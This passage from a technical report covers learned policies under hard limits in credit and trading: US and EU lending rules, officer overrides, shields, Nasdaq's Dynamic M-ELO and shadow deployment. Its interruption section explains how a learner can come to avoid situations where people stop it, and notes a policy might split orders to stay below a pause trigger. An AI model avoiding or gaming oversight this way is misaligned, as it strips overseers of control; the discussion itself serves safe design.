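The same formula can test whether an increase is worthwhile. Suppose a customer has a 5% chance of default, the loss after default is 70%, and the CCF is 50%. Raising the limit from $1,000 to $1,200 adds $100 of exposure and $3.50 of provisions. At 4% interest a month, the customer's average balance over the next three months would have to grow by about $31 to cover the added provisions.

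The model that Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues used to predict balances had a typical error of about $132. Some of this error would cancel out when comparing two predictions for the same customer, but their tests measured only the error in the balance itself. In a simulator built on these predictions, the learned policy earned more than simple alternatives, such as raising everyone's limit, but this is weak evidence that it would earn more from real customers. The researchers recommended involving a human analyst in the final decision.

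Banks can also use score bands to restrict the choices. FinRegLab gives the example of a $10,000 limit for a customer with a high score and a $1,000 limit for one with a lower score.

### Giving reasons for a refusal in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give consumers specific reasons for a refusal or tell them they have a right to ask for them. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The reasons it gives must be the principal ones, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

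The reasons in a refusal notice must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If a bankruptcy rule triggered an automatic refusal, the notice must name the bankruptcy. If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the model scored. If the score fell into a grey band and a loan officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

A lender that generates reasons from its model alone will therefore sometimes give false ones. In the example, the policy would have approved a loan of $8,000. If the lender had then offered $5,000, an explanation based on the score might have cited a short credit history, when the real reason was insufficient income for the requested amount. A lender can send such a counteroffer and the reasons in a single notice, and need not send another if the applicant declines.

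The refusal in the example is harder to explain because it resulted from the default risk, the affordability test and the rate cap together. "The loan would be unprofitable" would probably not be specific enough, since a reference to the lender's internal standards is insufficient under Regulation B. The most defensible notice would name the applicant's income and the main factors behind the default estimate. To write that notice, the lender needs a record of the original proposal and of every rule that changed it.

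The CFPB addressed machine learning directly in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), which said that a lender may not use an algorithm too complex for the lender to give accurate reasons for its decisions. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), an entry in the National Consumer Law Center's online library. The duty to give specific reasons still applies, because it comes from the law and Regulation B. It also applies when a lender refuses a customer's request for a higher credit limit.

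Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that, from 21 July 2026, the bureau removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special lending programmes. None of these changes concerns the reasons for refusal. Under the effects test, a neutral rule could be unlawful because it excluded far more people from a protected group, even if the lender did not intend this. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the changes gut the bureau's enforcement of fair lending. The changes remove one legal reason for a lender to check whom its hard eligibility rules exclude, though deliberate discrimination remains illegal.

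### The EU's AI Act and Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays those duties until 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. They were previously due to start on 2 August 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

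A system already in use on the new date will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender can rely on this exemption fairly easily if it leaves its model alone, but may find it harder to show that the design hasn't changed significantly if it keeps retraining its policy.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain which lending systems are high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) dates the drafts to 19 May, with a consultation until 23 June. Under the guidelines, a system that assesses the applicant and sets the price in one process is high-risk, but one that only sets prices is not, even if it uses a credit score from elsewhere. The policy that proposed $8,000 at 39% would be high-risk if it estimated the default risk itself.

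The Commission treats a creditworthiness system as high-risk when it is used for essential services, which include higher credit card limits but not premium cards or holiday loans. It also excludes systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud and those that only monitor the lender's exposure after it has granted credit. Most of the gateway would therefore fall outside the high-risk category, even if some of its checks used AI.

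The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers loans of up to €100,000, including very small ones that the previous directive left out, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). Some national dates may differ. JD Supra's *Italian Legislative Decree implementing CCD2* says that lenders in Italy have until 90 days after the Bank of Italy issues its detailed rules, if that is later than 20 November 2026.

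Skadden's *EU and UK Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection* (2025) explains that lenders must assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent excessive debt. Expected profit alone therefore does not justify a loan. Article 18 of CCD II requires an assessment before the agreement and again before any significant increase in the total amount of credit, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Implementation decree CCD II and consultation on the commission rules*. A policy like Rappi's would need that check before each such increase.

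Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026) reports that each country must take its own measures against excessive interest rates and total costs under the directive. The directive sets no single EU rate cap, so a lender operating in several countries needs a separate setting for each.

Consumers can also ask for a person to review an assessment that involved automated processing of their data. The review will achieve little if the reviewer can only run the same rules on the same data. The reviewer should at least be able to correct a wrong income figure or remove a debt that the applicant has already repaid.

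### Exceptions by loan officers

An exception, which many lenders call an override, is a person's decision to depart from a rule or a model's recommendation. For example, a loan officer who sees a signed contract for a new job might approve an applicant whom the model would reject.

A loan officer who overrides the model's rejection may be making a good decision, but the override can spoil the data for later training. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical in the lender's records and the model rejects them all. A signed job contract separates 100 of them, who have a 5% chance of default, from the other 900, who have a 30% chance. The officer asks to see contracts and approves only the 100 applicants who have one.

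A year later, the records show 100 loans to this kind of applicant and only five defaults. Nobody recorded the contracts, so a newly trained model estimates a 5% default risk for all such applicants. If the lender then approves the next 1,000, it will expect 50 defaults and get about 275.

A lender can also underestimate defaults. If its officers regularly refuse applicants who seem evasive on the telephone, the people who get loans will repay better than their recorded details suggest. If the lender then removes the officers and relies on the model, it will have more defaults than it expects.

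It helps to record the fact behind every exception in a form the model can use. If the lender records the job contract as verified future income, it can rerun the ordinary rules and may not need an exception. Excluding the exceptions from the training data avoids the false 5% estimate but leaves the model with no information about these applicants. Approving a random sample of them would provide that information but cause some extra defaults.

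Officers should not be able to make exceptions to legal limits such as the rate cap. For the lender's own rules, someone outside the sales team should approve each exception, and the lender should cap the number of exceptions. Officers also need to give their own reasons for a refusal. If an officer refuses an applicant who passed the score, the American commentary requires the notice to give the factors that the officer reviewed.

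### Good borrowers whom the rules exclude

Fixed rules can reject people who would have repaid. FinRegLab notes that rigid rules miss circumstances that would show whether an applicant can repay, which can increase both losses and unfair refusals. About a quarter of American adults have little or no traditional credit history, and low-income people, younger adults and households of colour are overrepresented among them. A rule that requires two years of credit history would exclude many of these people without considering anything else about them.

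Such a rule also worsens the selective labels problem. A model with a cut-off usually approves some members of a group, but a rule that excludes the whole group leaves the lender with no repayment data from it. Outside data on small businesses will also be limited, because a separate 2026 rule no longer requires lenders to collect the reasons for refusal, according to KPMG's *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and disparate impact liability*.

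How a lender should handle a hard rule depends on the rule's purpose. A minimum credit history is a crude way to predict default, and a good model can usually predict it better. The lender should normally turn such a rule into an input to the model, or reassess the people it rejects using other data. FinRegLab considers records of bank deposits and withdrawals promising for assessing applicants whom traditional data describe poorly.

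Affordability tests, rate caps and portfolio caps serve purposes that a more accurate default model would not. An applicant who is likely to repay may have to go without necessities to do so, and a thousand individually sound loans may all depend on the same local employer. These rules should stay hard, but they also exclude people from borrowing. Without the rate cap, the applicant in the example could have borrowed $4,892 at 39%, and the lender would have expected to earn about $51. A lender's default data cannot show whether the applicant is better off with no loan than with that one, which is a question for the legislators who set the cap.

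## How a policy learns and acts inside hard limits

A policy that trains with a gateway in place learns from rewards on the orders the gateway sent, which may differ from the orders the policy proposed. A firm can also build a limit into the training or into the list of actions the policy chooses from.

### Five ways to impose a limit

Suppose a policy buys shares once a minute and the firm wants it to buy no more than 40 at a time. The firm can subtract a *penalty* from the reward whenever the policy exceeds the cap:

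Reward = r − λ × c,

where r is the ordinary reward, c is the number of shares above the cap, and λ is the charge for each of them. If λ is half a cent, buying 70 shares costs the policy 15 cents in penalties. It will still buy 70 if the extra 30 shares save more than that. A larger λ makes violations rarer, but the policy may still commit them in market states that it seldom met in training.

A *constrained objective* keeps the limit separate from the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost cₜ as well as a reward rₜ. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

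J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d,

where d is the total cost the firm allows. The usual method combines the two in a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training improves the policy for the current λ, then replaces λ with the larger of 0 and λ + η(J_C(π) − d), where η is a small step size. Suppose the firm allows an average of 100 excess shares a day, the policy averages 400, and η is 0.00001. Ignoring the discount, λ rises by $0.003 a share, for example from 0.5 to 0.8 cents. It keeps rising until the policy meets the constraint, so the firm doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

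However, the constraint applies only to an average. If a policy exceeds the cap by 10,000 shares on one day in a hundred and obeys it on the other 99, its average excess is exactly 100 shares a day. Setting d to zero would in theory forbid every violation, because excesses cannot be negative and so cannot cancel out, but training finds only an approximate solution.

*Action masking* removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the policy can buy 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 shares, and would choose them with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%. If buying 60 or 80 shares is forbidden, the mask removes those two options and divides the other probabilities by their total, 60%. The policy then buys 0, 20 or 40 shares with probabilities of about 17%, 33% and 50%. Masking works best when the list of actions is short.

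*Projection* lets the policy propose anything and then moves the proposal to the nearest permitted action:

a* = argmin ‖x − a‖² over all x in C(s).

Here a is the proposed action, C(s) is the set of actions permitted in state s, and a* is the action in that set closest to a. With a single cap of 40 shares, a* is the smaller of a and 40. If the policy proposes to buy 80 shares on one exchange and 60 on another, under a joint cap of 100, the nearest permitted pair is 60 and 40.

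The nearest action within the limits is not always sensible. Suppose a policy proposes to buy 100 shares of one oil company and sell 100 of another, so that a change in the oil price has little net effect. If a cap cuts only the sale to 40, the firm is left with an exposure to the oil price that the policy never proposed. The firm should shrink both orders together or reject both.

Finally, an *outside checker* can reject any proposal that breaks a rule, without suggesting a replacement. The market usually changes little from one moment to the next, so the policy may propose the same order again. The firm therefore needs to include the rejection in the policy's inputs or limit the number of attempts.

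Engineers often use the word *shield* for code that masks, corrects or blocks actions while a policy is running. The table shows how each method would handle a purchase of 70 shares.

| Method | What happens | Compliance on every step? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The policy can buy 70 and loses some reward | No |
| Constrained objective | The policy can buy 70, and λ may rise during training | No, only on average |
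| Masking | The policy cannot choose 70 | Yes, if the mask is correct |
| Projection | The policy buys 40 | Yes, if a permitted action exists |
| Outside checker | The policy buys nothing | Yes, if buying nothing is permitted |

The last three methods work even if the training went badly, as long as every order passes through the check and the check has correct data. They cannot guarantee a limit that depends on something nobody knows yet. For example, a firm might want to trade no more than 10% of the market's volume in each minute. If 10,000 shares traded in the last minute, the check might allow the firm 1,000 in the next. If the firm trades all 1,000 but the market's total for that minute is only 6,000, the firm's share is about 17%.

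### The cost of a shield in a simulated market

*Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) combines several of these methods in one system. The policy had to sell 100,000 shares on two exchanges in a 390-minute trading day. It could sell no more than 10% of each exchange's volume in a minute, and its prices could not be too far below the market. The exchanges and more than 1,100 other traders were simulated in ABIDES.

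The researchers described the task as a constrained Markov decision process but enforced the limits with penalties and projection. During training, the policy paid a penalty of half a cent times the size of any violation in its original proposal, even though the shield corrected the order before it reached the market. After 4,000 simulated days of training, they tested it on 100 new ones:

| Strategy | Average cost (basis points) | Largest share of a minute's volume | Violations per day |
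|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with shield | 2.15 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Learned policy without shield | 2.05 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| Schedule following expected volume | 2.45 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Even schedule | 2.80 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Selling everything at once | 5.50 | About 100% | 0 |

At $50 a share, the shield's extra 0.10 basis points (hundredths of a percent) would cost $50 on a $5 million order. The difference was not statistically significant, and costs varied less from day to day with the shield. The policy without a shield had also trained with penalties, but the penalties evidently did not stop it from breaking the cap.

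Tightening the cap to 5% raised the average cost to about 3.5 basis points, while loosening it from 10% to 50% lowered the cost only from 2.15 to 1.85 basis points. This suggests that a moderate cap can add little to trading costs, at least in a market like the simulated one. The researchers did not test a market so thin that the policy could not finish its order within the cap.

The last row of the table casts doubt on the violation counts because it shows zero violations for a strategy that takes about 100% of a minute's volume, which must break a 10% cap. The shield's design is therefore better evidence of compliance than the zero in the first row, though even the shield relies on an estimate of market volume.

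Borjigin and He also proposed a daily *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that would let a regulator check that the orders complied without seeing them. They only simulated this step by checking the trading logs and using a mock verifier. A real proof would also need complete logs, since it cannot cover an order the firm left out.

### Proposals that earn the same reward

Projection can make different proposals earn the same reward. Under the 40-share cap, for example, proposals of 41, 70 and 400 shares all become purchases of 40. Training may teach the policy to propose at least 40 shares, but it provides no basis for choosing among larger numbers. The policy might propose 70 in one state and 400 in a very similar one, depending on its random starting values and what it learned in other states.

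If the firm then raises the cap to 500, the policy will buy 70 shares in the first state and 400 in the second. Its good results under the old cap are no evidence that either amount is sensible.

Masking leaves a similar gap. Suppose a Q-learning program starts every entry in its table at zero, and every action it tries has a cost, such as −4 or −6 cents a share. The program never tries the masked actions, so their entries stay at zero. When the firm removes the mask, those actions look better than any the program has tried.

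Penalising the original proposal, as Borjigin and He did, gives the policy a reason to propose 70 rather than 400, and 40 rather than 70. A policy that has learned this properly should keep proposing about 40 when the cap rises, which is much safer than jumping to 400. The firm can then retrain it under the new cap.

But a weak penalty may not be enough. In one test, Borjigin and He switched off the shield partway through a trading day. When volume rose on one exchange, the policy sold about 20% of that minute's volume, twice the cap. They concluded that the policy was exploiting its new freedom. If the policy was no longer learning and none of its inputs showed whether the shield was on, though, it would have proposed the same sale with the shield on, and the shield would have hidden the problem.

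A firm that expects to change its cap can give the policy the current cap as an input and vary the cap during training. The policy can then learn to plan for different caps, though the firm still has to retest it before raising the real cap.

Lenders face the same problem but take longer to discover their mistakes. Suppose a lender's maximum loan is $10,000 and its policy proposes $14,000 for one applicant and $30,000 for another. Both receive $10,000, so the lender cannot tell from their repayments whether the larger amounts were reasonable. If the lender raises the maximum to $20,000, similar applicants will receive $14,000 and $20,000. If those loans are too large, the lender may not find out for a year.

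### Recording both the proposal and the action

A firm needs to record both what the policy proposed and what the firm did. In trading, a single decision can produce three numbers. For example, the policy proposes 70 shares, the gateway sends an order for 40, and the exchange fills 25.

If the log contains only the policy's proposal to buy 70 shares, and not the smaller order the gateway sent, a policy later trained on the log may learn that buying 70 shares barely moves the price. If the log contains only the order, the firm cannot see how often the gateway corrects the policy. A rise in overrides from 1% to 30% of proposals would suggest a problem with the policy or its data, or a change in the market, even though every order still complied with the limits.

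Suppose that, as in the earlier lending example, cutting a loan from $8,000 at 39% to $5,000 at 36% reduces the chance of default from 25% to 23%. If a lender makes the smaller loans but records only the larger ones that the policy proposed, its next model will be trained to predict a 23% default rate on the larger loans. If the lender then makes 1,000 of the larger loans, it will have 20 more defaults than the model predicted. At a loss of 60% of the principal, these would cost $96,000.

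If a policy chooses at random among several actions, the log should also include their probabilities. In the earlier example, the policy chose 40, 60 and 80 shares with probabilities of 30%, 25% and 15%. Projection turns all three into 40, so the firm buys 40 shares 70% of the time, compared with 50% under masking. Anyone who uses the log to estimate how another policy would have performed needs to know which probability applies.

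The log should also record the policy's version, its inputs, and any limit that changed its proposal. Otherwise, the firm may be unable to reconstruct the decision after retraining the policy or changing the limit.

### When interruptions bias learning

People may also interrupt a policy for reasons unrelated to its task, such as investigating a suspicious data feed. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) examines how such interruptions affect learning. In its example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. The robot therefore receives less reward for going outside and may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

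Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the policy's action. They call a learning system *safely interruptible* if, with enough experience, it learns to act as would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Interruptions then don't lead it to seek or avoid situations where people tend to stop it.

Whether a system has this property depends on how it values the next step. Q-learning and a similar method called Sarsa both move their current estimate towards a target:

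Q-learning target = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, b) over all actions b

Sarsa target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the system actually takes there. Q-learning updates its estimate using the best available action in s′, even if someone prevents the system from taking it, whereas Sarsa uses a′, even if that action was forced.

Suppose a policy must choose between two exchanges. Trading on exchange A saves $2 now and leads to a second step that could save another $10, but staff pause the policy before half of these second steps, and a pause saves nothing. Exchange B saves $9 in total, and staff never pause the policy there. With no discounting, Q-learning values A at 2 + 10 = $12 and chooses it. Sarsa values A at 2 + (10 + 0)/2 = $7, so it chooses B and learns to avoid the exchange where staff pause it.

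Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses the action the policy would have taken without the interruption, which is another reason to record the actions a policy proposes. Their proof for Q-learning assumes a limited set of states and enough opportunities to keep trying every action. It does not cover the large neural networks in many trading systems. If staff always stop a policy during crashes, it cannot learn from its own trades how to act in them.

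A policy should account for permanent limits when it learns. Suppose it has 600 shares left to buy and 10 minutes in which to buy them. Under a cap of 40 shares a minute, it can buy only 400. A policy that plans as if the cap did not exist will wait too long. The Q-learning target should therefore take the maximum over only the actions that the cap permits in the next state.

A firm should probably let a policy plan for pauses that follow a known rule, provided the policy cannot influence the measurement that triggers them. If the firm always stops the policy when volatility passes a certain level, the policy should not build up a large position on the assumption that it can sell during a crash. But a policy that learns from these pauses may also find ways to keep trading when it should stop, such as splitting its orders so that measured volatility stays just below the level. The firm should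 keep unplanned pauses out of the policy's estimates.

### Aiden chooses how aggressively to trade

The Royal Bank of Canada's Aiden avoids some of these problems by giving its policy only a few actions. According to RBC Borealis, the policy chooses a level of aggressiveness, and other code turns that level into specific orders. The levels range from trading immediately at the price the other side is asking to doing nothing or withdrawing existing orders.

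A policy can be limited to choosing from a short list of aggressiveness levels, which other code translates into bids. It then cannot bid 80 for a share that trades at 50 unless that code translates one of the levels into such a bid. Engineers can test the code separately by running every level under many market conditions. They also need to test long sequences of choices, because a faulty policy might choose the most aggressive level every time. The disadvantage is that the policy cannot choose a better action that is not on the list.

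Aiden's inputs include several hundred measurements of the market and of its own recent behavior. Its reward depends on how its prices compare with the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the period. The developers trained it in a simulator based on historical data, where they could also make policies compete with one another.

Aiden's training method, proximal policy optimization, also limits how quickly the policy changes. It stops rewarding further movement once an action's new probability differs from the old one by more than a set percentage. Borjigin and He used the same method with a threshold of 20%. If a good action had a probability of 30%, raising it above 36% in one update would earn no extra credit. This makes training more stable but is not a trading limit, since many small updates can still produce a very different policy.

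### Nasdaq's Dynamic M-ELO

Nasdaq gives a learned policy even less freedom in Dynamic M-ELO. A Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO, trades halfway between the best bid and the best offer, but only after a short holding period. The wait helps patient investors avoid trading just before the price moves. Nasdaq set it at half a second when it introduced the order in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. In the dynamic version, the learned policy sets the wait for each stock.

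The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023) approved the design and describes its limits. The holding period starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds. Every 30 seconds, the policy can leave it unchanged or raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.50 milliseconds. In normal conditions, the holding period must stay between 0.25 and 2.50 milliseconds. The policy therefore needs at least two decisions to move from the starting value to the minimum and at least three to reach the maximum.

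A fixed rule overrides the policy when prices are unusually unstable. Whenever the best bid or offer changes, the system measures the range of the midpoint over the last three seconds. If the range exceeds a threshold, the holding period rises to 12 milliseconds for the next 750 milliseconds. Further instability restarts the 750-millisecond period. In Nasdaq's example, the range is 5 cents and the threshold is 3 cents, so the 12-millisecond holding period applies.

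Nasdaq sets the threshold so that the rule would have applied for about 1% of the previous trading day. After a turbulent day, the threshold will be higher, so the same price movement may no longer trigger the protection. The system also uses a 12-millisecond wait, longer than any the policy could have chosen, if the policy's signal fails to arrive and when trading resumes after a halt.

Nasdaq retrains the policy every week outside trading hours and deploys the new version only if it expects an improvement. It can change the weight of each input without the SEC's approval, but needs approval to change the list of 142 inputs, the permitted range, the step size or the fallback rule. It also promised to warn traders if it expects a new version to change either of the two main performance measures by 10% or more. Smaller changes could add up to a large one without a warning. For example, a measure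 that improved by 9% a week would almost double in eight weeks.

One critic, R.T. Leuchtkafer, told the SEC that identical orders in identical markets could have different holding periods after retraining, so the exchange would be exercising discretion over customers' orders, as a broker does. The SEC disagreed, because Nasdaq sets the procedure and the weights before each trading day. The SEC accepted that the details of the model are mostly unintelligible, but found that the policy could not leave the fixed numerical range however it weighed its inputs. This is a good argument for narrowing the policy's choices, since regulators can understand the range without understanding the model.

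The range does not ensure that the policy treats all firms fairly. Nasdaq tested fairness separately by comparing simulated results for the firms responsible for more than 95% of M-ELO activity. After Leuchtkafer objected to leaving out the other firms, Nasdaq tested them too and found no apparent bias.

### Results in simulation and in use

For the technical exhibit, *Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes*, Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues (2022) trained and tested the policy in a simulator. They used data from the first quarter of 2022 on 380 stocks, which made up 67% of M-ELO volume. They scored the policy on its *fill rate*, the proportion of incoming shares that traded, and its *markout*, the movement in the midpoint during the second after a trade. A lower markout is better, and a move from $50.00 to $50.01 is a markout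 of about 2 basis points.

Compared with a fixed wait of 10 milliseconds, the policy increased the fill rate by 20.3% and reduced the markout by 11.4%. Kafkes and colleagues add these figures to get an overall improvement of 31.7%, but the sum has no clear meaning. The results varied between shares. The median reduction in markout was only 3.8%, and for a quarter of the shares the markout got worse by at least 1.1%.

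They also tested fixed waits and random changes within the permitted range. A fixed wait of 0.25 milliseconds filled more orders than the policy did, but with a worse markout. Such tests are practical because the range is narrow, but they do not quite establish the worst case, since a faulty policy might choose the shortest wait at the wrong moments.

Kafkes and colleagues had to guess when traders would have cancelled their orders under a different holding period, and they based these guesses on each trader's past behavior. They found that their simulator slightly underestimated the number of trades at 10 milliseconds. That was a reasonable check, but it could not show how traders would react to the new system.

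*Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* (Basar, 2024) reports that Nasdaq finished introducing Dynamic M-ELO in the second quarter of 2024. Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, said that volume and fill rates had each risen by 20%. The increase in fill rates is close to the simulated result, but Friedman gave no figure for markout, which a shorter wait could make worse.

M-ELO orders were still in use in 2026. An SEC notice that year on longer trading hours excludes them from a new night session, citing the same rule number as the 2023 approval. The exclusion does not show whether Nasdaq has changed the policy or its permitted range since the 2023 approval.

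### Rules that a computer can prove

Narrowing the actions is harder for a language-model agent that can call many different programs. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes requiring a mathematical proof that each action complies with the firm's rules before the agent can carry it out.

Compliance staff would write the rules in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle would translate them into Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. When the agent proposed a trade, another program would combine the trade's details with current data, such as the firm's available capital, and use Lean to verify that the trade met the rule. The system would block any trade that failed this check.

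Suppose the firm has $100 million available and the agent proposes to buy 50,000 shares at the market price. If the last price was $190, the order is worth $9.5 million and passes. But if the shares cost an average of $205, the firm will spend $10.25 million. The proof was correct at $190, but nobody could prove in advance that the firm would pay that price.

The translation into Lean can also be wrong. The 10% rule might apply to each trade or to the day's total. If Aristotle translates it as a limit on each trade, based on capital at the start of the day, the agent can make ten trades of $9 million each and use $90 million without breaking the rule. Lean can prove that each trade satisfies the formal rule, but not that the rule matches what the compliance staff intended. Rashie identifies the translation as the system's main vulnerability, partly because an attacker might manipulate it.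 Staff should therefore test the formal rule on examples with known answers, including a series of trades.

Rashie argues that the checks would be fast enough for trading and cites an average of 5 microseconds. That figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for controlling access to computer systems, not from tests of the proposed trading system. Checking one simple permission may be much easier than checking trading rules that depend on changing market data.

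Rashie would also use a language model to translate a failed proof into a plain-language explanation. If a loan was refused because the applicant's debt payments were too high relative to income, the lender could name the exact rule in its refusal notice. A fixed sentence for each rule would be simpler and less likely to introduce an error than an explanation written by a language model.

Ordinary code that compares two numbers is enough for a single cap. A proof is more useful for checking the whole gateway. For example, a firm could try to prove that no sequence of accepted orders can take its holding above the position cap, even if every waiting order fills. The proof would fail for the earlier gateway, which ignored waiting orders, and the firm could correct the mistake before the policy placed its first trade.

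## Shadow deployment before live use

In *shadow deployment*, a firm runs a new policy on live data alongside the baseline policy, which still makes the real decisions. The firm can then see, without risking money, how the new policy behaves, which a proof that the gateway enforces its limits does not show.

### A shadow run on one order

Suppose a broker has 240 minutes to buy the remaining 48,000 shares of the pension fund's order. The baseline policy buys 200 shares every minute, and the broker wants to replace it with a learned policy.

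The broker copies every live input to the learned policy and stores it with a timestamp. The learned policy should have no login for the exchange, so a coding error cannot turn a recorded decision into a real order. A lender should give its shadow policy the credit report already obtained for the baseline, because a second enquiry would cost money and might appear on the applicant's credit file.

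The broker then records what the learned policy proposes and how long it took. If the policy proposes an order for 500 shares 80 milliseconds after the inputs arrive, the fair price for comparison is the one available at that moment, since the policy could not have traded earlier.

Next, the broker sends the proposal through a copy of the gateway and logs any override. Shadow orders sent through the real gateway would count toward the position cap, and the gateway might then block the baseline's orders.

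To compare the two decisions, the broker can use a score that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for controlling communication networks:

Δ = Ĉ(s, a_new) − Ĉ(s, a_base),

where Ĉ is a model that predicts the cost of an action in state s. If the predicted cost is 1.1 cents a share for buying 500 shares and 0.8 cents for buying 200, the score is +0.3 cents and the learned policy looks worse. But if the baseline has rarely bought 500 shares in a minute, the prediction for 500 has little data behind it. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which decisions to investigate than for deciding which policy is cheaper.

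Staff should investigate the largest disagreements between the two policies and a random sample of the other decisions. Some disagreements will be real differences in strategy, while others will come from faults, such as a live system that supplies monthly income to a model trained on annual income. The random sample matters because a fault that affects both policies, such as a frozen price feed, may leave them in agreement.

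Finally, the broker judges the run against criteria it wrote down before the run began. Otherwise, staff can explain away failures or extend the run until the figures look good. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a test of software that routes tasks among AI agents, recommends fixing the criteria in advance and checking the results separately for each kind of task, because a good average can hide harm in one of them. A broker might check calm and volatile markets separately, and a lender might do the same for salaried and self-employed applicants.

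### Whose position the policy sees

After the first minute, the baseline has 47,800 shares left to buy. If the learned policy had been trading, it would have had 47,500 left. The broker must choose which number to give the learned policy for its next decision.

With the real number, every decision responds to a real situation, but the baseline created those situations, so the run tests only single decisions. A policy designed to buy quickly and then slow down might propose 500 shares every minute, because its inputs never show the order ahead of schedule.

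When the policy works from imaginary positions, the broker sees the whole sequence of decisions but must assume that each imaginary order filled, and at what price. This version shows how the policy would pace an order, while the version with real positions is better for finding faults. Running both side by side takes few extra resources.

### Backtests, simulators and paper trading

People use these terms loosely, but the methods differ in where the data come from and what happens to the policy's orders.

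| Method | Market data | What happens to the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Historical | A program assumes they filled at past prices |
| Simulation | Artificial, or historical with modelled reactions | A simulated market fills them |
| Paper trading | Live | A simulated account fills them |
| Shadow deployment | Live | The firm records them while the baseline trades |

A simulator can test conditions that may not occur during a shadow run. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money. Some tested their algorithms in invented scenarios, some in past periods of market stress, and some in both. The better firms quickly added new stressed periods to their test data. The review describes firms moving from simulation to small pilot trades in the live market, but does not mention shadow runs.

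The assumed fills can determine which policy looks best. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, ran language-model and conventional trading policies on the same artificial price paths under six sets of assumptions about fills, delays and costs. Xue compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The τ between near-ideal and stressed execution was 0.82 in calm markets but 0.21 in volatile ones. Both figures come from a two-asset market, and their error ranges are wide and overlap. The rankings were much more stable with ten assets.

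In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared backtests, paper trading and live trading over the same dates. They paper traded 14 methods from June to September 2026, then traded four of the most successful with real money for four weeks. Ten of the 14 methods earned more in paper trading than in backtests over the same period, so backtests were not always too optimistic.

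Paper trading came closer to the live results than backtests did. Its average error in the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 0.94, compared with 1.91 for backtests, but its error in the return itself was only about 9% smaller. The gap between intended and actual prices was about six times as large in live trading as in paper trading. None of the four methods beat holding Bitcoin, although they were chosen for their good results in paper trading. A test of four methods over four weeks is too small to show how large the gap usually is, but it does show that an exchange's own paper-trading system can misstate execution prices.

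### Faults that a shadow run finds

Shadow runs are good at finding data faults. The firm can run the recorded inputs through the version it tested offline and check that the outputs match the live copy's. FinRegLab warns that updates to open-source tools can change a credit model's outputs after deployment, or make earlier results impossible to reproduce.

Shadow deployment also reveals delays. In the paper trading by Yu and colleagues, the average time from decision to execution was about 19 seconds for machine-learning methods and 523 seconds for language-model agents. A policy meant to act every minute cannot work with a delay of almost nine minutes. A firm should look at the slowest 1% of decisions as well as the average, because the slowest are likely to come when the market is busiest.

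The copied gateway shows how often the policy would have broken a limit. To check for unstable decisions, the firm can send the policy the same inputs twice, or change an input price by one cent. If the proposed order jumps from zero to 500 shares, staff should find out why before the policy trades live.

There is some direct evidence that live inputs expose faults that offline tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software updates for robots and similar agents, first in an isolated environment and then in shadow. The shadow stage found 17 more cases per run of behavior drifting from the rules, and 8 of the software retrying actions erratically. The isolated tests had found none of these retries, which appeared only with live timing.

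A trading firm may find fewer faults of this last kind because the exchange never replies to a shadow order, so the firm cannot see how the policy handles a late confirmation or a partial fill. EU and British rules separately require firms to test that their algorithms work properly with the exchange's systems.

### Whether an order would have filled

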